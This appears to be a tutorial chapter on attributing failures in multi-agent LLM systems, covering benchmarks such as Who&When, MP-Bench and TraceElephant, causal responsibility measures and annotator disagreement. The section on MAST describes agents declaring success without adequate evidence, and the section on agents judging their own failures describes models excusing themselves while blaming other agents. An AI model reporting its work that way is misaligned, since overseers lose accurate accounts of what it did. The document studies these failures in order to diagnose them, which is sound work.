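The usual definition comes from the benchmark *Who&When*, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success. Let τ be a run with steps a₁ to a_T, and let Y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Now imagine a second run, τ⁽ᵗ⁾, that is identical up to step t, takes the correct action at step t, and continues correctly from there. A wrong action at step t is decisive if

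Y(τ) = 0 and Y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 1

When several steps meet this condition, the benchmark picks the earliest:

t* = min { t : aₜ is wrong, Y(τ) = 0 and Y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 1 }

The responsible agent is the one that acted at step t*. Without the condition that aₜ is wrong, step 1 would nearly always be blamed, because almost any run would succeed if everything after step 1 went correctly.

Suppose five agents handle a cancellation for a customer who has paid until 31 May:

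| Step | Agent | What it did | Would correcting this step save the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity | Confirmed who the customer was | Nothing to correct |
| 2 | Billing | Misread the paid-up date as 13 May | Yes, the later agents would use 31 May |
| 3 | Planning | Scheduled the cancellation for 13 May | Nothing to correct, given what it was told |
| 4 | Checking | Approved the plan without opening the billing record | Yes, it would see the wrong date and send the plan back |
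| 5 | Accounts | Ended the service on 13 May | Nothing to correct, given an approved plan |

Steps 2 and 4 are both decisive errors. The rule attributes the failure to the billing agent because it acted first, but choosing the earlier error is a convention. The cancellation failed because one agent misread the date and another didn't check it. Neither mistake alone would have caused the failure.

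Knowing which mistake came first also doesn't help much in deciding which to fix. If the billing agent misreads 2% of dates and the checking agent skips half its checks, 1% of cancellations will have the wrong date. Halving either rate halves the failures, so the company should start with whichever is easier to fix. The checking agent may be the better choice, since better checks would also catch other agents' mistakes.

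Such cases are common enough that Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, consider blaming a single step or agent often ill-posed. They found that several different interventions could repair the same failed run. One compromise is to keep the convention but also record the other mistakes. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) gives each of 263 failures a primary label for the earliest mistake that the evidence supports, and secondary labels for separate problems, such as carrying a known failure forward.

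### Who&When and three ways to search a log

*Who&When* contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts named the responsible agent and the decisive step for each failure. They were uncertain about 15% to 30% of the labels and discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. Only the agreed label counts as correct in the benchmark, although an evaluator could instead keep several attributions.

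Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three ways for a language model to find the error:

- **All-at-once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step-by-step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a decisive error.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats the process on that half until one step is left.

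The best methods identified the agent in 53.5% of cases and the step in 14.2%. Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac (2025), in *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, give separate figures for systems that an algorithm assembled and systems that people designed by hand. These are the results when the model did not know the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Agent, assembled systems | Step, assembled systems | Agent, hand-designed systems | Step, hand-designed systems |
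|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All-at-once | 53.0% | 14.5% | 52.9% | 2.1% |
| Step-by-step | 28.3% | 17.8% | 34.3% | 6.9% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

On the assembled systems, all three methods found the right step less often than a random guess would. All-at-once was much better than the other two at naming the agent at fault, probably because it helps to see what each agent did before blaming one. It also used the fewest tokens, about 17,000 per log from a hand-designed system, compared with 35,000 for binary search and 88,000 for step-by-step.

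The step-by-step method stops too soon if the model wrongly flags a sound step. If the real error is at step 20 and the model wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, the method has only a 38% chance of getting that far. Binary search can't recover once it picks the wrong half of the log, and its first choice, which covers the whole log, is the hardest.

### Telling an introduced error from an inherited one

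In the cancellation example, the wrong date appears in steps 2, 3 and 5. A model that looks for wrong dates will flag all three steps, although the planning and accounts agents only passed on the date they received. Later methods deal with inherited errors in different ways.

**ECHO**, the method that Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac propose, does so only indirectly. For each step, it shows the model that step and its immediate neighbours in full, the key decisions from steps two or three away, and short summaries of more distant steps. Three copies of a model, each with different instructions, then each name a culprit, and ECHO combines their answers in a vote weighted by confidence. One possible set of instructions is to follow how errors spread, but none requires the model to decide whether a step received its mistake from an earlier one. ECHO makes its summaries by searching for certain phrases.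 Those it uses to find spreading errors include "error", "failed" and "unable", which would not appear when an agent confidently passes on the wrong date.

Even so, ECHO identified the right agent in about 68% of cases and the right step in 27% to 28%. Its final design identifies the agent and the step separately. An earlier version that identified both together found the right step in 44% of cases on the shorter logs of the assembled systems, compared with 27% for the final design.

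*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents **TraceElephant**, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems. It defines the decisive step differently, as the step where failure became inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that agent misses it. The cancellation failure would therefore be attributed to the checking agent at step 4, rather than to the billing agent at step 2 as in *Who&When*.

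This rule makes clear what a checking agent is for, but it depends on judgement more than its formal version suggests. Formally, failure is inevitable only when every possible continuation fails. The accounts agent could have looked up the date itself before ending the service, so by that definition failure wasn't inevitable until step 5. The annotators have to decide which recoveries an agent was responsible for making. Before discussion, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, the latter just below the usual minimum for acceptable agreement.

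TraceElephant records what each agent received as well as what it produced. *Who&When* records only what each agent produced, and Chen, Wang and colleagues judge that at least 21% of its failures can't be attributed reliably from that alone. A log of outputs would show that the planning agent scheduled the cancellation for 13 May, but might not show whether the instructions it received contained that date. With full records, the best method that only reads the trace identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. With outputs alone, these figures fell to about 54% and 17%. Letting the method rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy to 33.3%.

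Early errors were the hardest to find in one of the systems, Magentic-One, in which a lead agent directs several specialists. Step accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of a run and 52% for errors in the last third. A bad plan may look reasonable until something that depends on it fails.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether each agent introduced a mistake or inherited it. In its example, a system was asked which US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but an agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error reached the final answer. Tracing the flow of information would link all these steps without showing where the answer went wrong.

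BLADE works in three stages:

1. A model estimates which earlier steps each step depends on.
2. It audits up to two of the likeliest sources for each step. The receiving agent may have used the source faithfully, introduced an error (a "breach"), passed on an error that was already there, or repaired one.
3. The model reads the whole log with these findings and names the decisive step, which can be one without a finding.

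For the cancellation, BLADE should report a breach at step 2, where the billing agent misread the record, and an inherited error at step 3. It should also report a breach at step 4, because adopting information without verifying it counts as one. The final stage would then choose step 2 over step 4, because BLADE follows *Who&When* in choosing the earliest.

Guo and colleagues compared BLADE with seven other methods on 1,228 failed runs, using the same decision model, Jev, throughout. BLADE had the best or joint best step accuracy on all five sets of runs. Averaged across the sets, it found the right step in 57.6% of cases, compared with 52.0% for all-at-once. Dependency information alone gave mixed results, but adding the audits raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points on each of the four sets where they tested this.

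The choice of model seems to have mattered more than the method. These are the step accuracies on *Who&When*, again without the correct answer to the task:

| Method and model | Assembled systems | Hand-designed systems |
|---|---|---|
| All-at-once, as reported alongside ECHO | 14.5% | 2.1% |
| ECHO with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.2% | 26.8% |
| All-at-once with Jev | 50.0% | 24.1% |
| BLADE with Jev | 54.0% | 31.0% |

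The all-at-once method, which reads the whole log, did far better with Jev than before, and on the assembled systems it found the step that caused the failure nearly twice as often as ECHO. On the hand-designed systems, BLADE beat all-at-once by only about four runs.

BLADE's average of 57.6% also overstates how well it would do on ordinary failures. Three of the five sets come from *Who&When Pro*, a collection of 12,326 failures that researchers created by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the errors that turned a success into a failure. The labels are therefore much more reliable than an annotator's opinion, but they can still miss a second decisive error, such as a checking agent's failure to notice the injected one.

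Injected errors are much easier to find than natural failures. BLADE identified the right step in 80.9% of the Magentic-One runs with injected errors, but in 31.0% of the natural failures of the hand-designed systems, which also come from Magentic-One. Run length explains part of the gap, since accuracy on the injected errors fell to 56.1% in runs with more than seven agent steps. The audits were also less informative on natural failures. On *Who&When*, a step where the audit found a breach was the decisive one 11.9% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the injected errors in Magentic-One.

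### Testing the blame by running the agent again

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with a label. For natural failures, the label is an expert's opinion about what would have happened if one step had been different. An evaluator able to restore the system's state at each step can test that opinion by changing the step and rerunning the agent from there.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the decisive step in coding agents' failed runs on SWE-bench Verified. They restarted an agent many times from different points in its failed run and recorded how often it then succeeded. If it succeeds in 60% of restarts from just before step 12 but only 10% from just after, step 12 lowered its success rate by 50 percentage points. The step with the largest drop is the decisive one. Each failed run took an average of 331 restarts.

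Four language-model judges then marked the first mistake in 47 of these failed runs, giving 162 labels in total. At 66% of the labelled steps, the agent's measured chance of success didn't drop, and only seven labels matched the decisive step. The two newest judges also reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs, while a human annotator found a mistake in at most one of those ten. But when Shen and colleagues tested ten human-labelled steps, the chance of success didn't drop at five of them either.

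Noise may have hidden some drops. With 16 restarts on each side of a step, a real drop from 50% to 40% would not show up about a third of the time. But large drops were also rare. Only four of the 95 distinct steps that Shen and colleagues tested this way showed a drop of 20 points or more.

The measured drop is also not quite the same as a decisive error, because it compares what the agent did with what it usually does. If the billing agent misreads almost every date in a certain format, its chance of success is already low before it reads the record and hardly falls afterwards, even though correcting the misreading would save the run. The experiment therefore shows that the labels were a poor guide to where this agent's chance of success changed, but it doesn't prove that they were wrong about the mistakes.

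A company that wants to restart failing runs automatically needs to know where to restart them. In calculations from the recorded runs, restarting at the measured point raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%. Restarting where a judge had seen the first mistake lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

Other methods use reruns to divide blame among steps or to train models. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) replaces one step with a new attempt by the same agent and measures how the outcomes change. It then uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide responsibility among steps that interact. So far, its validation uses invented cases with known causes. *AgenTracer* uses replays and injected faults to train a small model to find errors from the log alone, which would avoid the hundreds of restarts. Rerunning steps is unsafe on live systems, where it might send a second payment.

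### MAST and the kinds of failure

The company can use MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, to check whether its agents keep failing in the same way, which a list of decisive steps doesn't show. MAST sorts failures into 14 types in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of the results. Researchers derived it from more than 1,600 trajectories. A run can have several types of failure, so nobody has to choose a single cause.

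In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (2026), Sebin, Jha and colleagues applied MAST to 310 trajectories from ITBench, where agents diagnose faults in computer systems. The mean recall in this table is roughly the share of the correct diagnosis that the agent found:

| Model | Trajectories | Mean recall | Failure types per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
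| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

Sebin and colleagues conclude that stronger models typically fail because of one isolated problem, while weaker models accumulate small errors until the run fails. The numbers broadly fit this pattern, but 2.6 types per failed run is more than one isolated problem, and a count doesn't show that one error led to another.

They also compared failed runs with successful ones to separate fatal flaws from harmless ones. Kimi K2 repeated a step in more than 90% of its successful runs, so repetition alone is not fatal. An engineer may also have good reason to query the same measurement several times while waiting for a service to recover. An evaluator who read only the failed runs could easily have blamed repetition for the failures.

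Incorrect verification, in which an agent declares success without adequate evidence, was the strongest predictor of failure. It was 52% more common in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones. Sebin and colleagues call it fatal in one part of their analysis and recoverable in another. Both descriptions are understandable, because an agent that doesn't check its diagnosis will sometimes be right anyway.

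The type of failure can still suggest a repair. For Gemini, they recommend requiring outside evidence, such as an alert that has cleared, before the agent may finish. For Kimi K2, which often stopped too early or failed to stop when it should have, they recommend having ordinary software control when the run ends. In their earlier work, rewriting prompts to fix memory problems improved performance by at most about 15.6%, while structural changes, such as adding an agent to summarise progress, improved it by up to 53%. The company can use these comparisons between failed and successful runs to choose which repair to try, but it will have to run the repaired agent to find out whether the flaw was causing the failures.

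## Assigning blame when experts disagree

In the failed cancellation, the billing agent misread the customer's paid-up date, and the checking agent approved the plan without opening the billing record. Two support managers could agree on every fact in the trajectory and still disagree about which agent was at fault, partly because "fault" covers several questions. An agent's action can help cause a failure that the agent was not responsible for preventing, and an agent that was responsible can have a good excuse.

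### Cause, responsibility and blame

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives each of these words a mathematical definition. The analysis starts with a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations for how they affect each other. For the cancellation, let M be 1 if the billing agent misreads the date, S be 1 if the checking agent skips the record, and E be 1 if service ends early. Opening the record would have exposed the wrong date, so:

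E = min(M, S)

In a simple case like this, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Service would have ended on time if either M or S had been 0, so both agents' actions were causes.

Causation is all or nothing, but responsibility has degrees:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event in question. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any single vote decides the election, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of responsibility of 1.

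Both agents in the cancellation have a degree of responsibility of 1, because correcting either action would have been enough. If the planning agent had also entered the wrong month, and either error alone would have ended service early, the billing agent's degree would fall to 1/2. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that this measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

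Blame also depends on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define it as the expected degree of responsibility given that knowledge. In Halpern's example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

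If the checking agent had reason to think that 2% of dates were wrong, its degree of blame for skipping the record is 0.02. If its instructions had warned that half the dates in this format were misread, its degree of blame would be 0.5, even though its action and the result were the same. Halpern notes that legal arguments often depend on what someone should have known rather than what they did know.

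Psychologists define responsibility more broadly. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) draws on a tradition in which responsibility means being accountable for an event, and blame means deserving moral criticism after allowing for excuses. Both judgements depend on whether the person acted intentionally and freely, could foresee and prevent the outcome, and had a duty to prevent it. In one of the paper's scenarios, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings, one of which has workers inside. A platoon leader who knows about the workers chooses that building, and a soldier who also knows carries out the order. All three helped cause the workers' injuries, but the general didn't know anyone was inside and the soldier was under orders.

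The two support managers could disagree in the same way. One might blame the checking agent because checking is its job. The other might blame the person who wrote the agent's instructions, because they required it to check only whether the plan was complete. Even if both managers agreed that the agent should have checked the date, they might disagree about blame if the billing system had been down at the time.

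The company can work out whether to repair the agent or rewrite its instructions by deciding what the agent should have done with the information it had. This doesn't require anyone at the company to decide whether software deserves moral criticism.

People who share a definition of cause can also choose different causal models. Halpern points out that a model with no variable for smoking cannot identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer. Similarly, a manager who considers only the agents' actions will never trace a failure to the instructions the agents were given.

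### The strategy an expert expects

Experts judge a step by comparing it with what they think the agent should have done. A decisive error is a mistake whose correction would have saved the run, so experts need to know the correct action to identify one. But a task can often be done in several reasonable ways, and an expert who expects one of them may see a mistake where another sees none.

Suppose the streaming company asks a team of agents how many customers left in May. At step 1 the planning agent chooses last month's exit survey as the source, and at step 4 the data agent fails to remove test accounts from it. The final number is wrong. One manager thinks only billing records are good enough and flags step 1. Another accepts the survey and flags step 4. Both have read the trajectory correctly. They disagree about how the company should count customers, so reading it more carefully wouldn't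 settle which step is to blame.

### MP-Bench: three experts and every step

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) introduces MP-Bench, a benchmark built to record expert disagreements over blame. It contains 289 trajectories of agent teams working on general assistant tasks. Of these, 169 come from the hand-built system Magentic-One and average 33 steps. The other 120 come from automatically assembled teams and average eight steps.

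The researchers hired three experts with at least five years' experience in AI, after interviewing candidates and checking their work on test cases. Each expert independently labelled every step as correct or incorrect, and for each incorrect step wrote down what was wrong and what the agent should have done. The researchers gave them no preferred strategy. The work took about 346 hours in total.

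| Experts who flagged the step | Share of all flagged steps | Consensus rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 16.2% | 100% |
| Two | 27.8% | 67% |
| One | 56.1% | 33% |

These shares imply that when one expert flagged a step, each of the other two also flagged it about 48% of the time, on average. The shares exclude steps that no expert flagged, on which all three agreed.

MP-Bench keeps all the flagged steps and ranks them by consensus rate, so that engineers can look first at the ones everybody considered wrong. A language model reads each trajectory three times and lists the mistakes it finds. The researchers pool its three lists into a ranking in the same way, then compare that ranking with the experts' using a score called nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain):

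DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG of the model's ranking / DCG of the ideal ranking

Here gᵢ is the value of the step in position i, and steps lower in the ranking count for less. Suppose all three experts flag step 2 of the failed cancellation, where the billing agent misread the date. Two flag the skipped check at step 4, and one flags step 5 because the accounts agent didn't look up the date itself. A model ranks step 4 first, step 2 second and step 3, which no expert flagged, third. Using the number of flags as each step's value gives:

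| Position | Divide by | Model's step (flags) | Points | Ideal step (flags) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Step 4 (2) | 2.00 | Step 2 (3) | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | Step 2 (3) | 1.89 | Step 4 (2) | 1.26 |
| 3 | 2.00 | Step 3 (0) | 0.00 | Step 5 (1) | 0.50 |
| **Total** | | | **3.89** | | **4.76** |

The model's nDCG is 3.89 / 4.76, or 0.82. The main MP-Bench scores count only the first five positions and use exponential values, which give more weight to steps that several experts flagged. With values of 7, 3 and 1 instead of 3, 2 and 1, the same ranking would score 0.79.

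These are the main scores:

| Model | Hand-built systems | Assembled systems |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Best mix of three models | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Most models did far better than a random ranking. The exception was o3-mini, which scored slightly below random on the assembled systems with linear values. A separate LLM judge compared the models' explanations with the experts' and gave Sonnet's an average of about 8 out of 10.

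The mixes used one list from each of three models, so they had no more lists than a single model did. On the hand-built systems, even ten lists from Sonnet scored only 0.48, so the variety of models seems to have helped. The gain on the assembled systems is less certain, because Sonnet scored 0.79 there in one test and 0.77 in another with the same settings, a difference nearly as large as the gain from mixing.

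Most of the improvement came from combining different models, even when one company had made them all. Three OpenAI models together scored 0.48 on the hand-built systems, and the mixes that included Anthropic's Sonnet scored 0.49 to 0.50. The paper strongly recommends combining models from different families, but here that added only 0.01 to 0.02.

### Were the earlier labels to blame?

Language models had done badly on *Who&When*, the earlier benchmark with one agreed error per failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (ICML 2026) attributes such results largely to "limitations in existing benchmark designs". The researchers argue that models could already find failures, but benchmarks accepted only one answer and marked other reasonable ones wrong.

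This is probably part of the explanation, but MP-Bench can't show how much, because several other things changed too:

- **The metric.** *Who&When* gives nothing for a near miss. In the cancellation example, a model that named only step 5, which a single expert flagged, would still get an nDCG of 0.21.
- **The instructions.** *Who&When* asks for the one mistake that decided the outcome. MP-Bench asks both experts and models to list every mistake, including repeats of the same one. Noticing that a step is wrong is easier than working out whether it caused the failure.
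- **The sampling.** MP-Bench pools three answers from each model, and most models scored higher still with ten.
- **The models.** Most of those in MP-Bench are newer than the ones in the original *Who&When* tests.

In tests by Guo and colleagues, a newer model also did much better on *Who&When* itself, with its labels unchanged. A fairer test of the claim would score the same model answers against both kinds of label.

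The researchers also suggest that repeated sampling reflects different perspectives, and they advise against a temperature of zero, where a model's answers vary least. But temperature made little difference for most models. Sonnet's overall score was 0.587 at zero and 0.592 at the highest temperature, and GPT-5.1's was 0.552 at both. Only the small Qwen model did clearly worse at zero.

Treating every lone flag as a perspective has a similar problem. An expert who spent the average 31 minutes on a 33-step trajectory had less than a minute per step, and could easily have missed or misread something. If three experts had the same standards but each independently noticed only half of the mistakes, all three would flag 14% of the steps that anyone flagged, close to MP-Bench's 16.2%.

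The percentages can't distinguish oversight from a difference in strategy, so they don't show that the experts were careless. The experts' written reasons could help separate the two. Researchers could show an expert a colleague's flag and reason, then ask whether the expert had missed the problem, which would indicate an oversight, or would have done the same thing, which would indicate a real disagreement.

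### The case for a single answer

Blaming a single step can give an engineer a useful place to start, even if that step isn't the only cause of the failure. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Repair or Resample?* on 536 failures of agent teams. A program replayed each failed run up to a suspicious step, gave the agent advice about the problem there, and let the run continue. One such attempt per failure repaired 20.1% of the failures, compared with 6.9% for restarting the whole task up to three times. Giving advice at a random step or at the last step also worked less well than giving it at the suspicious step.

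Scores are also easier to compare when each failure has a single labelled step. A 30% score means the method found that step in 30% of failures, while an nDCG of 0.44 depends on how many experts there were, how many ranked positions count and how much weight each flag gets.

Researchers settle disagreements between annotators in several ways. Chen and colleagues had TraceElephant's annotators review uncertain cases together until they all agreed. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) uses a majority vote among three annotators. Luan and colleagues gave the final decision to a fourth person, who read the full trajectory and all three annotations and could overrule the other annotators even if they agreed.

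### What a single answer hides

A single label can make a disputed failure look as clear as an obvious one. Luan and colleagues published the individual annotations as well as the final ones, so it is possible to see how much the final labels conceal. A full annotation included the faulty step and the kinds of problem found there:

| First three annotators | Failures | What the fourth annotator decided |
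|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 210 | Kept the answer in 187, changed it in 23 |
| Two against one | 214 | Sided with the majority in 124 and the minority in 48, gave a new answer in 42 |
| All different | 112 | Chose one of the three in 77, gave a new answer in 35 |

When the original three annotators split two to one, the fourth sided with the majority only 58% of the time. The fourth annotator could also be wrong, but a two-to-one majority is clearly weak evidence here. In 100 of the 536 failures, the final annotation matched none of the original three.

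Majority voting also fails when everyone gives a different answer. *TRAJDEBUG* dropped 24 of its 110 failed coding runs because no two annotators had chosen the same step. Yu and colleagues also dropped every question on which their two experts disagreed. Dropping these cases gives cleaner labels but removes the hardest cases, so a method will probably do worse on a company's ordinary failures than on the benchmark.

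Individual labels can also show how much of a low score is due to model error. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled unsafe agent trajectories. Their answers matched the final labels 84.7% of the time on average for the kind of harm, but only 60% to 72% of the time for how the agent failed. The best model matched 16.5% of the final labels for how the agent failed. Ambiguity explains a little of that low score, but most of it is due to model error.

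The company can keep every expert's flags and reasons and still choose one step to repair first. It shouldn't choose by consensus rate alone, though MP-Bench's ranking suggests doing so, because the rate reflects how obvious a mistake is, not how serious. If only the security expert, one of three, notices that an agent disclosed a billing address before verifying the customer's identity, the consensus rate is 33%, but the company should still repair that step first.

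The rate is also imprecise with three experts. If half of all experts would flag a step, a panel of three has a one in eight chance of flagging it unanimously and the same chance of not flagging it at all.

Some disagreements are for management to settle. If the experts disagree about whether agents may use the exit survey to count departures, the company can decide, write down the rule and judge later runs by it.

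### Does discussion improve judgement?

Annotators usually agree more after they have talked. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, traced language models' errors to the parts of the prompt that had influenced them. Two annotators separately classified how each analysis had turned out and what kind of failure it revealed. They then discussed the categories and classified more cases. Only the coding errors have figures from both stages:

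| Judgement | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of the analysis | 47.4% of 19 cases | 88.2% of 34 cases |
| Kind of failure | 58.3% of 12 cases | 83.3% of 24 cases |

The first increase is too large to attribute to chance, but the second is less certain because it rests on few cases. The 19 and 34 cases add up to the roughly 53 coding errors in the study, so the annotators were probably judging new cases after the discussion rather than repeating answers they had already settled. None of these cases involved an agent working through a long task, where agreement may be harder to reach.

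The annotators may have learned from the discussion to see things they had missed, or only to use the same word for the same thing. Tan and colleagues describe its purpose as aligning definitions and resolving ambiguities, which sounds more like the second. Training two pairs of annotators separately could test this. If each pair agreed internally but the two pairs disagreed, the discussion would mainly have produced conventions specific to each pair.

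A shared rule for assigning blame can produce high agreement even on agent failures. Luan and colleagues gave their three annotators a guide and practice cases, and told them to choose the earliest step where an agent could have acted differently and where the trajectory connected the error to the failure. All three chose the same step in 73.9% of failures. MP-Bench's experts had no such rule and could flag any number of steps, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the rule probably accounts for much of the difference. The rule makes counts of failures more consistent, but the earliest step that fits it may not be the best one to repair.

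How far to trust a label also depends on what it describes. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) treats labels about an agent's reasoning as less reliable than labels tied to something concrete, such as a file the agent produced, even though its three experts reached a kappa of 0.85 using the same rubric.

High agreement can also come from a shared starting point. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted an annotation of each coding failure, and two people then reviewed the trajectory and finalised the labels. Their kappa was 0.78 to 0.94, but the shared draft may account for some of that agreement.

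Independent readers can blame the same step for a failure even when that step didn't matter. Shen and colleagues restarted coding agents from different points to measure their chance of success. They also compared a human's labels with those of Claude Opus 5.5, and the two gave exactly the same answer for 15 of 30 failed runs. But only two of the 23 steps the human labelled as mistakes were in the part of the run that the restarts showed to be decisive, and ten came after the agent had passed the point of no return.

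### Agents that judge their own failures

Companies increasingly have agents explain failures, including the agents' own. Psychologists describe an actor-observer asymmetry in people, in which someone who arrives late blames the traffic while the person waiting blames the latecomer's laziness. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do something similar.

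GPT-5.1 wrote 200 short records of failures, each with two plausible causes. In one, an agent is asked to "clean up the code" and deletes unused functions. The failure could be blamed on a vague request or on the agent for not asking what it meant. Each model read each record twice, prompted once as the agent that had done the work and once as a reviewer of another agent's work. Both times it had to choose between an internal cause (the agent) and an external one (such as the request).

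Half of the records were about a person and an agent, and half about two agents. These are the results for three of the six models on the records with two agents:

| Model | Excused itself but blamed another agent | Blamed itself but excused another agent | Same verdict in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 3% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 10% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 8% | 61% |

The first column was larger than the second for all six models. Inconsistency alone would have made the two about equal, so the role in the prompt shifted blame in the expected direction. The effect was usually weaker when the other party was a person. In records involving a person, GPT-5.1 excused only itself in 5% and blamed the agent in both roles in 94%.

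These models hadn't done the work, so the test shows the effect of telling a model that it had. The test also can't show whether the self-excusing or the critical verdict was more accurate, because the records have no correct answer.

Li and colleagues ran a second test in which the cause of each failure was known. An agent answered questions from documents that another component had retrieved. The cause was external if the documents lacked the necessary evidence, and internal if the evidence was there but the agent answered wrongly. Changing the model's role still changed many verdicts, but in this test the prompts explicitly told the model to act as a defensive executor or a critical observer, so some of the effect may come from the model following instructions.

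Li and colleagues reduced the problem by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to state its first reaction, argue against it and then decide from the evidence. On financial questions, the share of cases in which it excused itself but not others fell from 22.7% to 5.4%, and the share in which it identified the true cause rose from 50.0% to 71.2%. The training and test questions came from the same collection, so the gain may be smaller on other questions.

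An agent can also appear to excuse itself because of its position in a chain of agents. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a supply chain of six agents and introduced a fault at one of them. When each agent belonged to a different company, GPT-4.1 Mini agents found the true origin 6.1% of the time if it was their own company and 37.2% of the time if it was another. Arslan attributed this difference to position, because accuracy varied with position in almost the same way when all six agents belonged to one company and had no outsiders to blame. An agent at the origin sees the fault arrive in its incoming documents, so it suspects someone earlier in the chain.

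There is also some evidence that people are more self-serving than language-model agents when assigning credit and blame. In a two-player game in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), humans showed a larger gap than the agents between the credit they took for gains and the blame they accepted for losses.

An independent auditor can still misplace the blame if it starts from the agents' own accusations. The agents in Arslan's supply chain filed reports that could include a line naming the suspected origin, and a separate model, the auditor, read the reports to find the fault. When no agent had named the true origin, the auditor found it only 4.1% of the time. Deleting that line but keeping the agents' observations raised accuracy in these cases to 45.2%. But when at least one agent had named the true origin, the deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%.

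With these figures, hiding the agents' suspicions improves overall accuracy if the agents all miss the true origin more than about 26% of the time. The streaming company could estimate this rate for its own agents by introducing known faults into test cancellations. Until then, it could have the auditor commit to an answer based on the billing records and tool calls before reading whom the agents blame.

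## Consistency across repeated runs, raters, users and tasks

If the streaming company tests the same agent on cancellations twice, it will probably get two different success rates. The score can change for several reasons, and the company can measure each one by repeating one thing and keeping the rest fixed:

| What varies | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's behaviour | It verifies the customer's identity in one run and skips this in the next | The same task |
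| One grader's verdicts | An LLM judge fails a reply as pushy, then passes it an hour later | The grading of the same run |
| The choice of grader | One manager accepts a discount offer that another rejects | The grading, with another grader |
| The choice of tasks | A disputed charge is harder to handle than a plain cancellation | The test, with new tasks |
| The user | The agent picks the wrong account when a customer has two | The request, with another user's records |

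Human graders alone can introduce a lot of variation. Two GDPval experts agreed 71% of the time, maintainers accepted only 68% of patches their projects had already merged, and more than half of the flagged steps in MP-Bench were flagged by only one expert. An evaluator who runs each task once and has one person grade it sees none of this variation.

### At least one success, or success every time

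Two measures summarise repeated runs of a task. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k runs, and pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, and a pass^3 of 0.7³, or 34%.

An evaluator should use pass@k when failures do little harm and someone can recognise a success. A programmer who asks for three patches and reviews them thoroughly needs only one to be good. The better measure is pass^k for an agent that closes a company's accounts every month, because each failure does damage. If each of the streaming company's customers asks to cancel once, the ordinary success rate gives the share of customers whose cancellation works, but an evaluator can also use pass^k to see whether the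 failures come from the same few kinds of request.

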